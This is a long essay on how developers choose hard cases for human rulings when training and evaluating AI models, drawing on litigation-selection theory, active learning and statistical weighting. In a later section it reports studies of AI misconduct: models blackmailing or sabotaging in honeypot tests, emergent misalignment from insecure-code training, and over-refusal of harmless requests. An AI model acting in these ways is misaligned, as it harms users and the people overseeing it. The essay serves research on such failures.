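| Distance from the standard, in error deviations | Two judges differ | At least 1 of 12 judges dissents | At least 4 of 12 judges on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Almost 100% | 85% |
| 1 | 27% | 87% | 11% |
| 2 | 4% | 24% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.6% | Almost 0% |

With twelve judges, the looser rule lets in many fairly clear cases, while the stricter one keeps almost only boundary cases. Of about 300,000 distinct scenarios that Zhang and colleagues examined, more than 220,000 seriously divided at least one pair of models, but only about 70,000 divided most of the models.

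### When the judges share a bias

The even split appears only if the judges' errors centre on the standard that people apply. If both models are 2 points too strict, their verdicts flip at 48 while people's flip at 50. The kept cases then cluster around 48, and people will rule for a direct answer in 90 percent of them. If both models are 2 points too lenient, people will do so in only 18 percent. A lopsided set of rulings may therefore reflect the gap between the models and the people who rule, rather than how permissive those people are.

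The errors must also vary from case to case. If one model always flips at 47 and the other always flips at 51, the developer keeps exactly the requests that score between 47 and 51. People with a standard of 50 would approve a direct answer in about 78 percent of the kept cases. If the models flipped at 42 and 46, the same people would approve a direct answer in every kept case. Fixed differences like these are plausible when two companies train their models to different styles.

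When both models share a large bias, people don't see some cases. If both are 10 points too strict, then more than 99 percent of the time they will both refuse a request that scores 46. People would want a direct answer to that request, but they will almost never see it because the models agree. For the same reason, they would never have seen the request for a vaccine essay that all of OpenAI's models refused.

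Models share many of their mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had AI judges choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. On RewardBench, a standard test for such judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

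These figures allow a rough estimate of the share of errors a disagreement filter would miss. If two judges were each wrong 8 percent of the time and their errors were independent, the second would share only 8 percent of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.56, the second would share about 60 percent of them, and the filter would discard all of those cases. On a set of safety questions, where the three models averaged 71 percent accuracy and the correlation was 0.60, the same calculation puts the shared portion at about 72 percent.

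Hossain and colleagues checked whether the models were failing together only because the same items were difficult. When they adjusted for difficulty, measured by how weaker models did, the correlation between frontier models barely changed on RewardBench and fell slightly on the safety questions. But a wrong label would also look like a shared mistake, and these tests have one correct answer per item, whereas informed people may disagree about a boundary case. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't carry over to rulings, though the direction probably does.

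Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, were built on the same base, or were individually accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with one another. Pairing a frontier model with a small open-weight one (one that anyone can download) cut the correlation to 0.07. However, the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so many of the disagreements would be mistakes by the weaker judge.

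Some shared errors also lean in the same direction, which moves the cluster of kept cases away from the human standard. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of AI judge, on scoring work against a rubric. Both kinds tended to give lower scores than human raters, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. A tendency to avoid top marks is one of several possible causes, which the data could not separate.

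### Other filters, other skews

Disagreement is only one way to pick cases. The table applies several selection rules to the legal-advice example, in which the standard is 50 and the judges' errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. The last row uses a separate made-up set of failures.

| Selection rule | Rulings for a direct answer | What the case set lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 84% | Many cases near the standard |
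| Two judges differ | 57% | Ordinary requests |
| Two judges agree | 86% | Up to half of the cases near the standard |
| Two judges differ, and the generator won't write anything above 52 | 63% | Dangerous requests |
| Failures that users report | 95% | Failures that pleased the user |

Keeping only the cases on which the judges agree gives nearly the right proportions, but it removes up to half of the cases near 50, where rulings are most useful for locating the standard. A model that put the standard at 48 or 52 would contradict only about 3 percent of the remaining rulings. Rulings on disputed cases locate the standard well but describe ordinary use badly, so a developer who wants to know both the standard and ordinary use needs both agreed and disputed cases.

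The generator's refusals remove cases from one end of the scale. In the example, this changes the proportion only slightly, from 57 to 63 percent, because most disputed cases lie near 50. The gap in coverage is more serious, as with the biological and chemical risks that were scarce in the stress test.

For reported failures, suppose an AI system refuses 40 requests it should have answered and answers 10 it should have refused. Half of the users who were wrongly refused complain, but only one in ten of those who were wrongly answered do, because they got what they asked for. The developer therefore receives 20 complaints about refusals and one about an answer. All 21 complaints are justified, and making the system more permissive is a reasonable response to them, but wrong answers make up 20 percent of the failures and only about 5 percent of the complaints.

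Complaints that go to court are filtered even more narrowly. *Visible to the Court* (2026) examined AI-related opinions of US federal courts and found that most disputes were between companies, about intellectual property and consumer protection. Courts often disposed of claims on procedural grounds before considering the harm. Several kinds of harm that appear in lists of AI incidents were rarely litigated. A developer who took cases from court opinions would therefore build a quite different set from one who took them from incident reports, even if both used only real events.

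Cases chosen to show a suspected weakness can also exaggerate it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested a tool for applying legal rules with several parts and exceptions. On tasks chosen for having such rules, the tool beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by up to 41 percentage points. On six tasks drawn at random from a large collection, most of them simpler, it beat them by 1 to 3 points. The larger figure may be accurate for the hard tasks, but it is far from typical.

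### What generated cases lack

Unlike settling a lawsuit, discarding a generated case doesn't resolve a dispute, because there never was one. If the developer saves the discarded cases with every model's verdict on them, it also has the kind of information that court records lack about settled disputes.

No one has money at stake in a generated case, either. In litigation, higher stakes make a trial more likely, but a disagreement threshold of 1.5 applies equally to questions about the tone of a wedding toast and about a drug overdose. Unequal stakes therefore can't tilt the verdicts as they may in malpractice trials, but important cases are also no more likely to reach a human unless the developer adds importance to the selection rule.

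Lawsuits are expensive, which screens out some weak claims. *The New Pro Se* (2026) studied federal lawsuits by people without lawyers and found that complaints flagged as AI-written cited more law but were dismissed more often. One explanation it offers is that legal merit plays a smaller part in the decision to file once drafting a complaint takes little effort. Generated cases cost even less to produce, so cost screens out almost none of them, and the selection rule almost entirely determines which ones get a ruling. Developers need such a rule because human rulings still cost money.

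The litigation models also have thousands of parties, each pursuing its own interests, whereas a developer usually sets the filter alone and can shift the resulting rule even if every ruling is correct. Dutz, Shao and colleagues (2025) modelled this kind of influence in *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*. In their model, a high court always applies its own standard, and a lower court learns from the high court's rulings, in one version by copying the ruling on the most similar past case. A litigant who knows how both courts work picks the cases.

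In the legal-advice example, suppose people have ruled for a direct answer at 40 and for a referral to a lawyer at 60. A model that copies the nearest ruling will switch from answering to referring at 50, which is correct. If the developer then adds a correct ruling for a referral at 51, the model will switch at 45.5, halfway between 40 and 51, and wrongly refuse about 13 percent of all requests. This error occurs because the developer added a close case on only one side. Adding another correct ruling, for a direct answer at 49, would move the switch back to 50.

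Dutz and colleagues show that when cases have several features and the lower court divides them with a straight boundary, two well-chosen cases are enough to teach it any achievable rule. An existing ruling can make a rule unachievable if the rule would decide that case differently from the high court. A broad set of earlier rulings therefore limits which rules a few later ones can teach.

The model is deliberately simple, and Dutz and colleagues doubt that we can learn much from it about real American courts. Parts of it fit AI developers better. A lawyer has to choose from actual disputes, but a developer can have a language model write whatever case is needed. The developer also knows more about how its language model learns than a lawyer knows about how judges learn. A careless selection rule could move the standard in the same way, even if the developer didn't intend it.

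### Whether bad rulings come back

Rubin and Priest expected bad legal rules to improve because such rules cause losses, and people who suffer losses go back to court. In the two-rule model, a bad rule that nobody challenges stays in force forever. This process would therefore correct bad AI rulings only if someone challenged them.

Challenging a ruling after deployment would require the conversation, some sign that the answer was wrong, a link to the ruling behind the answer, and a person with the authority to decide again. The link is easiest to supply if the model looks up past rulings as it answers, because a log can record which ones it used. If the model was trained on the rulings, their effects are mixed together, and the developer may be unable to trace an answer to any of them.

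There are good reasons to expect some correction. A developer can reopen a ruling at any time, without waiting for a plaintiff. In *Algorithmic Learning Foundations for Common Law*, Hartline, Linna and colleagues (2022) treat a common-law system as a learning algorithm and find that when going to court costs too much relative to the benefit, people bring too few cases and inaccurate outcomes persist in the disputes that settle. Reviewing an AI ruling could cost far less than an appeal, since a developer can run the whole case set through every new model and look for new disagreements. Users who meet needless refusals also have a reason to complain or switch to a competitor.

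But the user usually has little reason to contest a ruling. If the shopper gets an unhelpful answer to her question about the $800, she can rephrase it or ask another chatbot, and neither sends the ruling back for review. If the system wrongly helps someone cheat her, she may never learn that AI was involved. No user is in the position of Rubin's insurer, which expects thousands of similar cases and can pay to test the rule.

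Training can also remove the disagreement that would reopen a case. Suppose people mistakenly rule for referrals in cases that score between 45 and 50. The developer trains both judges on these rulings, and both now switch rulings at 45. The chance that the filter returns a request at 50 falls from 50 percent to about 1 percent. Parameswaran's court runs short of informative cases because its rulings change how people behave. Here the rulings would change the judges, so the requests could keep arriving without the filter returning them. More accurate models might not solve this if they also share more of their remaining errors.

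A ruling that contradicts a precedent may not displace it. In an extension of their model, Dutz and colleagues let the high court discard a precedent only when a new ruling leaves no rule of the permitted kind that fits all the rulings. If the permitted rules are straight boundaries, a few well-placed cases can create that conflict. A court that copies the nearest ruling can fit almost any set of verdicts by adding exceptions, so the conflict arises only if someone brings exactly the same case again. Large language models are closer to this second kind of court, and could probably treat a bad ruling as an exception without any visible conflict.

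Mistakes that annoy users, such as needless refusals, therefore seem likely to be corrected, while permissive mistakes that the models share seem unlikely to be corrected unless the developer looks for them. In Rubin's and Priest's theories, the pressure to change a bad rule arises without anyone planning it. For an AI system, someone would have to create that pressure, for instance by asking people to rule on randomly chosen conversations that nobody complained about.

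## What training experiments show about hard cases and ordinary behaviour

The calculations in the previous section model an AI system as a judge that applies a fixed standard or copies the nearest ruling. A language model is less predictable, because training it on one request also changes its answers to requests that nobody has ruled on. Only experiments can show whether a skewed case set changes ordinary behaviour. Several recent experiments are relevant, but most varied something other than how the cases were chosen.

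### Training with cases instead of rules

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, fine-tuned (further trained) two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Deepthought-8B, to reason about whether a request is safe before answering it. In one version, the reasoning went through a detailed list of safety rules. In the other, it followed a short instruction to respect the law and social norms, together with example cases. Each version used 500 training examples, based on the same harmful requests.

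The case-trained models resisted manipulation better than the rule-trained ones. An automated attack that rewords harmful requests succeeded against LLaMA-3-8B 30 percent of the time after training with cases and 38 percent after training with rules. For Deepthought-8B the two figures were almost equal. Training with cases also caused less over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) than training with rules, though both increased it.

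Jin and colleagues then switched from imitation to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that score well. They call their method case-augmented deliberative alignment. The table shows over-refusal on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to "eliminate" jobs at a company.

| Training | LLaMA-3-8B | Deepthought-8B |
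|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Imitating case-based reasoning | 14.8% | 13.4% |
| Preferring reasoned refusals to bare ones | 11.2% | 9.2% |
| Case-augmented deliberative alignment | 10.9% | 8.8% |

Over-refusal fell slightly, with LLaMA-3-8B refusing about 27 of the 250 requests instead of 30. This is surprising because every request in the training set was one that the model should refuse. The model lost a point for complying, got nothing for refusing without reasons and gained a point for refusing with reasons, so it could have earned a perfect score by refusing everything and explaining why. The fall in over-refusal counts against the view that rulings on hard cases must make ordinary behaviour worse.

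It is less clear that the cases caused this result. The reinforcement learning also penalised the model for departing from its earlier behaviour, and Jin and colleagues give this as one reason for the result. They did not train a rule-only model in the same way, so nobody knows whether rules would have done as well under that penalty. As of August 2026, they had not uploaded their code and data, so other teams could not easily check.

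The training requests came from BeaverTails-30K, a public dataset, and GPT-4o sorted them into twelve kinds of hazard. One asks for an untraceable poison, and another asks where to hide a camera to spy on a roommate. Few informed people would disagree about these, so they are not boundary cases, and they weren't chosen for having caused disagreement among models or people. The experiment varied the reasoning style and whether cases were used, but not the selection of cases. XSTest isn't a sample of ordinary use, though scores on three tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge changed by at most 0.3 points.

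### Training on one side of the line

In other studies, training on harmful requests alone made models refuse many harmless ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a model that learned to refuse harmful political requests. In the strongest configuration, unsafe behaviour on broader safety tests fell from 26 to 0.1 percent, but false refusals on XSTest rose from 2 to 74 percent. Milder versions of this trade-off are common. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 80,000 prompts on which the safety and over-refusal rates of 32 models had a rank correlation of 0.89.

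Jin and colleagues also trained on harmful requests alone, so one-sided cases can't be the whole explanation. They used 500 requests about many hazards, while the political study had a pool of about 40,000 on one subject. They also rewarded their models for giving reasons. When they instead trained them to give the same one-line refusal every time, the models refused many more harmless requests. A ruling with reasons may therefore do less damage than the same verdict without them.

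Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, investigated why correct refusals spread to harmless requests. Each training example moves a model's parameters in some direction, which depends on the example's gradient. For a given harmless request, let m be the log of the probability that the model refuses minus the log of the probability that it gives the right answer. After a small training step on harmful requests, m changes by roughly

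Δm ≈ η (r · h − a · h)

where η is the size of the step, h is the combined gradient of the harmful requests, r is the gradient from teaching the model to refuse the harmless request, and a is the gradient from teaching it to answer. Each product measures how closely two gradients line up. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, h lined up better with r than with a when the harmless request looked risky. A correct refusal to help someone fake a fall in a supermarket could therefore make the model less willing to help a shopper who really fell.

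The effect was much weaker for plainly harmless requests, whose gradients had little in common with those of harmful ones. Such spillover would therefore affect a question about a faked injury more than one about where to find a claim form. Chen and colleagues reduced the spillover by changing the training method, but they did not vary the selection of cases.

Two studies changed which cases the model saw. In *Safety for Whom?*, training on data from both sides of the boundary cut wrongful refusals on new test requests from 33 to 4 percent, while correct refusals fell only from 92 to 88 percent. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared two sets of harmless requests for use alongside harmful ones in training. One had about 22,000 general instructions from a public collection called Alpaca, and the other had only 248 requests, built around phrases from the harmful training data. The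 smaller set led to much less over-refusal than the general instructions did.

This is the best evidence that training on hard cases can improve behaviour on harmless requests, provided that some of the rulings allow the request. Picking cases that judges disagree on usually yields a mix of verdicts, unless the judges share a bias. The evidence is indirect, though, because the 248 requests look dangerous but have a clear right answer, which true boundary cases may lack.

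Checking the quality of answers can also remove hard cases from the training data by accident. *Safety for Whom?* found that 20 percent of the harmful prompts dropped out when a model wrote its own refusals in a single attempt, and that a repair step reduced the loss to 0.2 percent. Jin and colleagues filtered their 500 examples for the quality of the rule-based reasoning. For LLaMA-3-8B, only one of 135 requests about weapons of mass destruction passed this filter, compared with 353 of 1,000 about privacy. The filter did not apply to the later reinforcement learning.

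### Examples that are too hard to learn

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, varied the difficulty of training cases directly. They studied preference training, in which a model sees two answers to a request and learns which one people or an AI judge preferred. To measure difficulty, they trained reference models on half of the data and calculated their loss on each example in the other half:

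L = −log σ(m)

Here m measures how far training has moved the reference model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If m is 2, the loss is 0.13. If m is −2, because the model has learned to favour the wrong answer, the loss is 2.13. Examples with a high loss count as difficult, and the same ones tended to be difficult for models of different makes and sizes.

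In experiments on two datasets, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did better on AlpacaEval 2 when trained without the hardest 40 or 50 percent of examples. In this test, a judge compares a model's answers to 805 general instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. Dropping the harder half of one dataset and presenting the rest from easy to hard raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 15 to 27 percent and Llama-3-8B's from 18 to 25 percent. These figures adjust for length, which matters because the method favours longer answers. The gains on another test, MT-Bench, were much smaller.

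When Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40 percent of examples, performance did not recover, so wrong labels were not the main cause of the drop. They concluded that these examples exceeded what the models could learn. Across three models from the same family, the best share of the data to use rose from 64 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model. The leading models of 2026 may be able to use even more hard examples, but the experiment did not test them.

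This is the strongest evidence here that picking hard cases can make general behaviour worse. But an example that is hard for a model to learn isn't necessarily a boundary case. A ruling that a shop must pay for a 21-minute-old puddle decides a boundary case but is easy to learn, while a preference between two good poems may follow no pattern a small model can find. The researchers also removed hard examples without replacing them, so the training sets differed in size. Preference labels also don't include reasons, and reasons might have made difficult verdicts easier to learn.

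### When narrow training spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) recounts that the effect appeared only after training on insecure code, and not in a comparison model trained on secure code, an equally narrow subject. Narrow training alone therefore doesn't explain the misalignment, which weakens the suggestion that a few odd rulings will affect everything a model does.

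Insecure code resembles a set of bad rulings, and secure code resembles a narrow set of good ones. The experiment varied the quality of the answers, so it shows the danger of wrong verdicts more than of unusual cases. Narrow but correct training may still do some harm, since *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* notes that even secure code can weaken a model's safety a little. The paper therefore measures emergent misalignment as the difference between the model trained on insecure code and the one trained on secure code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the strength of the misalignment varied from one test question to another, so its spread is also hard to predict from the training topic alone.

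Good behaviour can spread too. Anthropic tried to stop its models from blackmailing people or sabotaging work in fictional tests called honeypots, in which bad conduct would help an AI reach its goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted temptation reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant's answers also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

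In a different set of cases, a user faces a dilemma, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and asks Claude for advice. A model generated the situations from sections of Claude's constitution, and Claude wrote the answers and then revised them to fit the constitution. This set had 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and worked as well as honeypot data about 28 times its size. It also did better on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour. The misbehaviour rate rose to 19 percent when the answers were not revised, but barely changed when the situations were not revised.

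Of these experiments, Anthropic's used the material closest to rulings on generated cases, and it varied both the kind of case and the quality of the answers. Its results suggest that training on hard dilemmas can improve conduct well beyond the situations they describe. However, the verdicts came from Claude rather than people, and no comparison model was trained on an equal amount of ordinary requests. The tests measured blackmail, sabotage and other misconduct, so a model could pass them all and still lecture the shopper about honesty when she only wants to know where to send a form.

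*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports more mixed results from training on a constitution. Versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b trained this way gave harmful answers to at most 1.4 percent of 313 disguised harmful requests, compared with 8.1 percent for the original, and showed no serious emergent misalignment. They also lied less often on factual questions early in the training, but the rate then rose almost to its original level. The comparison did not vary the selection of cases, so it does not measure the effect of that selection.

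Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, kept more things constant. They wrote four constitutions based on different ethical views and trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples each. Half of the examples were helpful answers to harmless requests, and half were safety cases, either from many categories or from a single one, such as harassment. Even the narrow sets made the models safer in categories left out of the training data. But the constitution that did best with broad cases was not always the one that did best with narrow ones, so the choice of cases can change which constitution seems to work best. The cases differed in topic, but not in difficulty or in how much people disagreed about them.

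### A few conflicts among many easy cases

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on documents about a fictional charter for choosing which ship to send on a trading run. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the choice that followed the charter was also the most profitable. In later decisions where the charter and profit conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning decisions, or 2 percent, with conflicts decided in favour of profit, that figure fell to 13 percent.

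The easy decisions fitted both motives, so the model could not learn from them which one should prevail. It learned that from a few conflicts. This is consistent with Dutz and colleagues' finding that a couple of well-placed cases can determine a rule. But the 164 decisions also contradicted the charter, so Baines and colleagues changed the verdicts as well as the cases. Their experiment shows that rulings on conflicts can have great influence, which makes wrong ones dangerous, but it doesn't show that correct ones would distort anything.

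When asked routine questions, both models described and endorsed the charter about equally often, so a developer who checked a model only with ordinary chat could miss a large shift in how it handles conflicts.

In another test, all the decisions followed the charter, but they illustrated only five of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air then followed the other two clauses 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had not been trained on the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The documents about the charter also contained examples of models following those two clauses, and the improvement shrank when the researchers replaced these examples with descriptions. A model may therefore only partly learn a rule that the case set omits, even if its training includes the rule itself.

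### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test would need one behaviour specification, one starting model and one pool of real requests. Researchers would draw, say, 2,000 requests from the pool at random and another 2,000 on which several AI models disagree. The same people would rule on both sets, and the researchers would train a separate copy of the model on each set of rulings. Both copies would then answer new requests of both kinds, and people would judge the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. The letters in the table stand for error rates.

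| Rulings used for training | Errors on new random requests | Errors on new disputed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests | A | B |
| Disputed requests | C | D |

Picking cases by disagreement has made ordinary behaviour worse if C is higher than A, and has improved behaviour in hard cases if D is lower than B. Both could happen, and a developer would then have to decide how much an error in each kind of case matters. The random requests already include disputed ones in their natural proportion, so comparing A with C shows the overall effect on ordinary use. Wrongful refusals and wrongful answers need to be counted separately, because a rise in one could hide a fall in the other.

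The test has to be fairly large. If one copy wrongly refused 2 percent of random requests and the other 3 percent, researchers would need about 3,800 requests per copy for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A test with 250 requests, the size of XSTest, would usually miss it.

In the earlier example with two judges, a direct answer was right for 84 percent of random requests but only 57 percent of disputed ones. The copy trained on disputed requests might therefore refuse more often only because its training included more refusals. To check this, the researchers could train a third copy on clear requests, 57 percent of which deserve a direct answer. If it refused as often as the copy trained on disputed requests, the mix of verdicts, rather than the closeness of the cases, would probably explain the difference. Two more copies, trained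 on random and disputed requests written by a language model, would show whether generated cases add a skew of their own.

None of the studies described above ran this experiment, though a developer may have done so without publishing it. Del Pinal and colleagues used the closest design, keeping the constitution and the number of examples fixed, but they compared broad topics with narrow ones. The closest testing method is from He and colleagues, who used disputed conversations to reword rules and checked the new wording on random ones, but did not train a model on the rulings.

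## Choosing and weighting cases so that rulings fit ordinary use

Until someone runs that experiment, developers have to choose cases without knowing how the choice will change a model's ordinary behaviour. They can still work out what they can learn from a set of cases about the decision standard and about ordinary use, because statisticians and machine-learning researchers have studied such choices for decades. The two-judge example showed that developers need both disputed and agreed cases to learn about the standard and ordinary use, but they also have to decide how many of each to collect and how to combine the rulings.

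### Seven verdicts or two hundred

Suppose the harm scores in the legal-advice example are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the developer wants to locate the standard for referring users to a lawyer within an interval 0.01 wide. If people rule on random requests, it takes about 200 rulings before the nearest scores on either side of the standard are typically 0.01 apart.

The developer can instead begin with a request that scores 0.5. If people want a referral for it, the standard is below 0.5, and the next request should score 0.25. If they want a direct answer to that one, the next should score 0.375. Each verdict halves the remaining interval, so seven verdicts reduce it to 1/128, or about 0.008. The advantage grows with the precision required. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta gives an example in which 20 verdicts replace a million.

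In machine learning, active learning means that the learning program chooses which examples people label. The disagreement filter resembles one form of it, a voting method called query by committee. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) analyses a committee of two. The program takes the next example from a random stream and picks two rules at random from all those that fit the verdicts so far. A person gives a verdict only if the two rules give different answers. In the legal-advice example, each rule is a possible standard inside the remaining interval. Once that interval is 0.01 wide, the two rules differ on only about one request in 300. The method therefore needs few verdicts but many requests, which suits a developer with a log of real conversations.

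Zhang and colleagues' stress-test filter differs from this in two ways. Its twelve models don't change in response to people's rulings, so it can keep returning cases that earlier rulings have settled. Its candidate cases also come from language models instead of users. Freund and colleagues preferred to filter naturally occurring examples, partly because of an experiment by Baum and Lang on handwritten characters. Baum and Lang's program constructed its own images to ask about, and many of them contained no recognisable character. Today's language models write readable cases, but some may still be cases that no user would send.

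### Where the shortcut fails

Seven verdicts are enough only if a single scale matters, the verdict flips at a single point, and people rule consistently.

Suppose half of the requests concern law and half concern medicine, and each subject has its own standard. Freund and colleagues show that a program that always picks the case with the most informative verdict may pick only legal cases, because halving the range of possible standards yields the same amount of information in either subject. After seven verdicts, it would have located the legal standard almost exactly but learned nothing about the medical one. If it then chose a medical standard at random, it would get about a third of medical requests wrong. This happens because the program ignores how common each kind of request is.

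The verdict may also flip twice, for example if the system should answer everything except requests in a strip 0.01 wide somewhere on the scale. A ruling outside the strip reveals almost nothing about where the strip is. If it could be in any of 100 places, finding it takes about 50 rulings on average. Dasgupta proves in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that choosing cases cleverly doesn't help in such a search. Callander and Clark's court also has trouble with this kind of hidden exception. However, one user's complaint about a bad answer can give the developer a case inside the strip, and halving will then find both edges quickly.

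Inconsistent verdicts do more damage when each question depends on the last answer. If the standard is 0.37 but people mistakenly approve a direct answer at 0.5, every later question will concern scores above 0.5, and the search will miss the standard. Asking several people about each case reduces this risk but takes more rulings, and people disagree most about boundary cases. In the theory that Dasgupta surveys, choosing cases also saves fewer rulings when no rule fits every verdict. If the best possible rule is wrong 10 percent of the time and the developer will accept one extra percentage point of error, choosing cases can cut the number of rulings by a factor of about ten at most.

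A search that starts badly may never recover, even with correct verdicts. In Dasgupta's example, applied here to legal advice, requests fall into four groups along the scale.

| Group, from the lowest scores up | Share of requests | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | Direct answer |
| Second | 5% | Referral |
| Third | 5% | Direct answer in the lower half, referral in the upper half |
| Fourth | 45% | Referral |

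If the developer starts with ten random rulings, there is a 60 percent chance that none of them concerns the second group. The developer then places the standard between the two large groups, where the third group lies, and asks only about requests near it. The resulting standard is wrong about the whole second group, which makes up 5 percent of requests. A standard just below the second group would be wrong about only 2.5 percent. The developer never discovers the mistake through further rulings, because they feel sure about the second group and don't ask about it. Starting with about 60 random rulings would cut the chance of missing the second group to 5 percent.

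### Weighting the rulings

Besides finding the standard, the developer may want to know how often a direct answer is right. Suppose 98 percent of requests are plain and 2 percent are contested, and a direct answer is right for 99 percent of the plain requests and half of the contested ones. A direct answer is then right for about 98 percent of all requests. But if the developer collects 100 rulings, 90 of them on contested requests, only about 55 percent will favour a direct answer, even if every ruling is correct.

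Weighting can correct this. Each case's weight is its group's share of ordinary use divided by its group's share of the case set.

| Requests | Share of ordinary use | Share of the case set | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98% | 10% | 9.8 |
| Contested | 2% | 90% | 0.022 |

The weighted rulings give 98 percent on average, but the ten plain cases carry nearly all the weight. The effective sample size of the 100 rulings, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², where w is a case's weight, is about 10. Usually, all ten plain rulings will favour a direct answer and the estimate will be about 99 percent. If one of them favours a referral, the estimate will drop to about 89 percent. If the set contains no plain cases, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

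When every case had its own chance of selection, statisticians use inverse-probability weighting. The standard form is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

estimated rate = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

Here N is the number of requests in the pool, yᵢ is 1 if ruling i favours a direct answer and 0 if it doesn't, and πᵢ is the chance that the selection rule picks the request behind ruling i. A request with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being picked stands for 1,000 requests, and one with an even chance stands for two.

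The developer should record these chances when picking the cases, because they may be impossible to reconstruct later. Recording them takes almost no effort, but it doesn't help if the selection rule gives some requests no chance at all, as a fixed disagreement threshold does. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, suggest picking from the whole pool at random some of the time and using the preferred filter otherwise. The more recent method in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) starts with a random batch of human judgments, then concentrates on the groups of people whose views a language model predicts worst. It keeps every chance above zero and weights the results accordingly.

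If the developer picks requests one at a time, each choice changes the chances for the next. Farquhar and colleagues therefore derive a different weight:

v = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

M is the total number of picks, m is this pick's position in the order, and q is the chance of picking the request at that turn. Random picks all get a weight of 1. For the first of 100 picks from a pool of 1,000, a request that was ten times as likely to be picked as it would be at random gets a weight of 0.19, and one that was a tenth as likely gets 9.1.

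When cases come from complaints or flags, nobody knows how likely each case was to be selected. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, show the error that can result. From a collection of conversations in which users had rated every response, they drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The error persisted as the samples grew, so more data made the wrong answer look more certain, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95 percent of the time.

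Weights are also more useful for measuring a model than for training one. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, weighting improved simple linear models but slightly worsened most of the small image-recognition networks. A network tends to fit its training examples too closely, which makes its errors look rarer than they are, while a set full of hard examples makes errors look more common. These two biases partly cancelled out, and weighting removed only the second. A language model with billions of parameters might react differently, but the result is a good reason to test weighted training before relying on it.

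*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that weighting leaves the unweighted set as skewed as before. An AI system that looks up past rulings as it answers will still find nine contested cases for every plain one unless its search takes the weights into account.

### Ordinary requests beside the hard ones

A developer can avoid extreme weights by including more plain cases from the start. Suppose the developer can afford 500 rulings and knows, from running a disagreement filter on the whole log, that 2 percent of requests are contested. The table shows the typical error in the estimated share of requests that should get a direct answer.

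| Case set | Contested cases | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests | About 10 | 0.6 |
| 9% contested | 46 | 0.5 |
| Half contested | 250 | 0.6 |
| 90% contested | 450 | 1.4 |
| All contested | 500 | No estimate possible |

The second row follows Neyman allocation, which *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) adapts to language models. It gives each group a share of the sample proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its verdicts. The even split is more useful here because it measures ordinary use as precisely as a purely random sample does, with 25 times as many rulings near the standard. In this example, a developer gives up very little by making half of the set random. The advantage of the even split would shrink if the filter often mistook contested requests for plain ones.

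*The Lottery Docket* (Epps and Ortman, 2018) similarly proposes that the US Supreme Court hear 20 to 40 appeals a year drawn at random from the final judgments of the federal appeal courts, alongside the cases it chooses. Like Schauer, Epps and Ortman worry about rules made from unusual cases, and they think random appeals would show the justices how their rules work in ordinary ones. They borrow Schauer's example of a case about a student's banner reading "BONG HiTS 4 JESUS", which was so unlike most school speech disputes that the decision gave lower courts almost no guidance.

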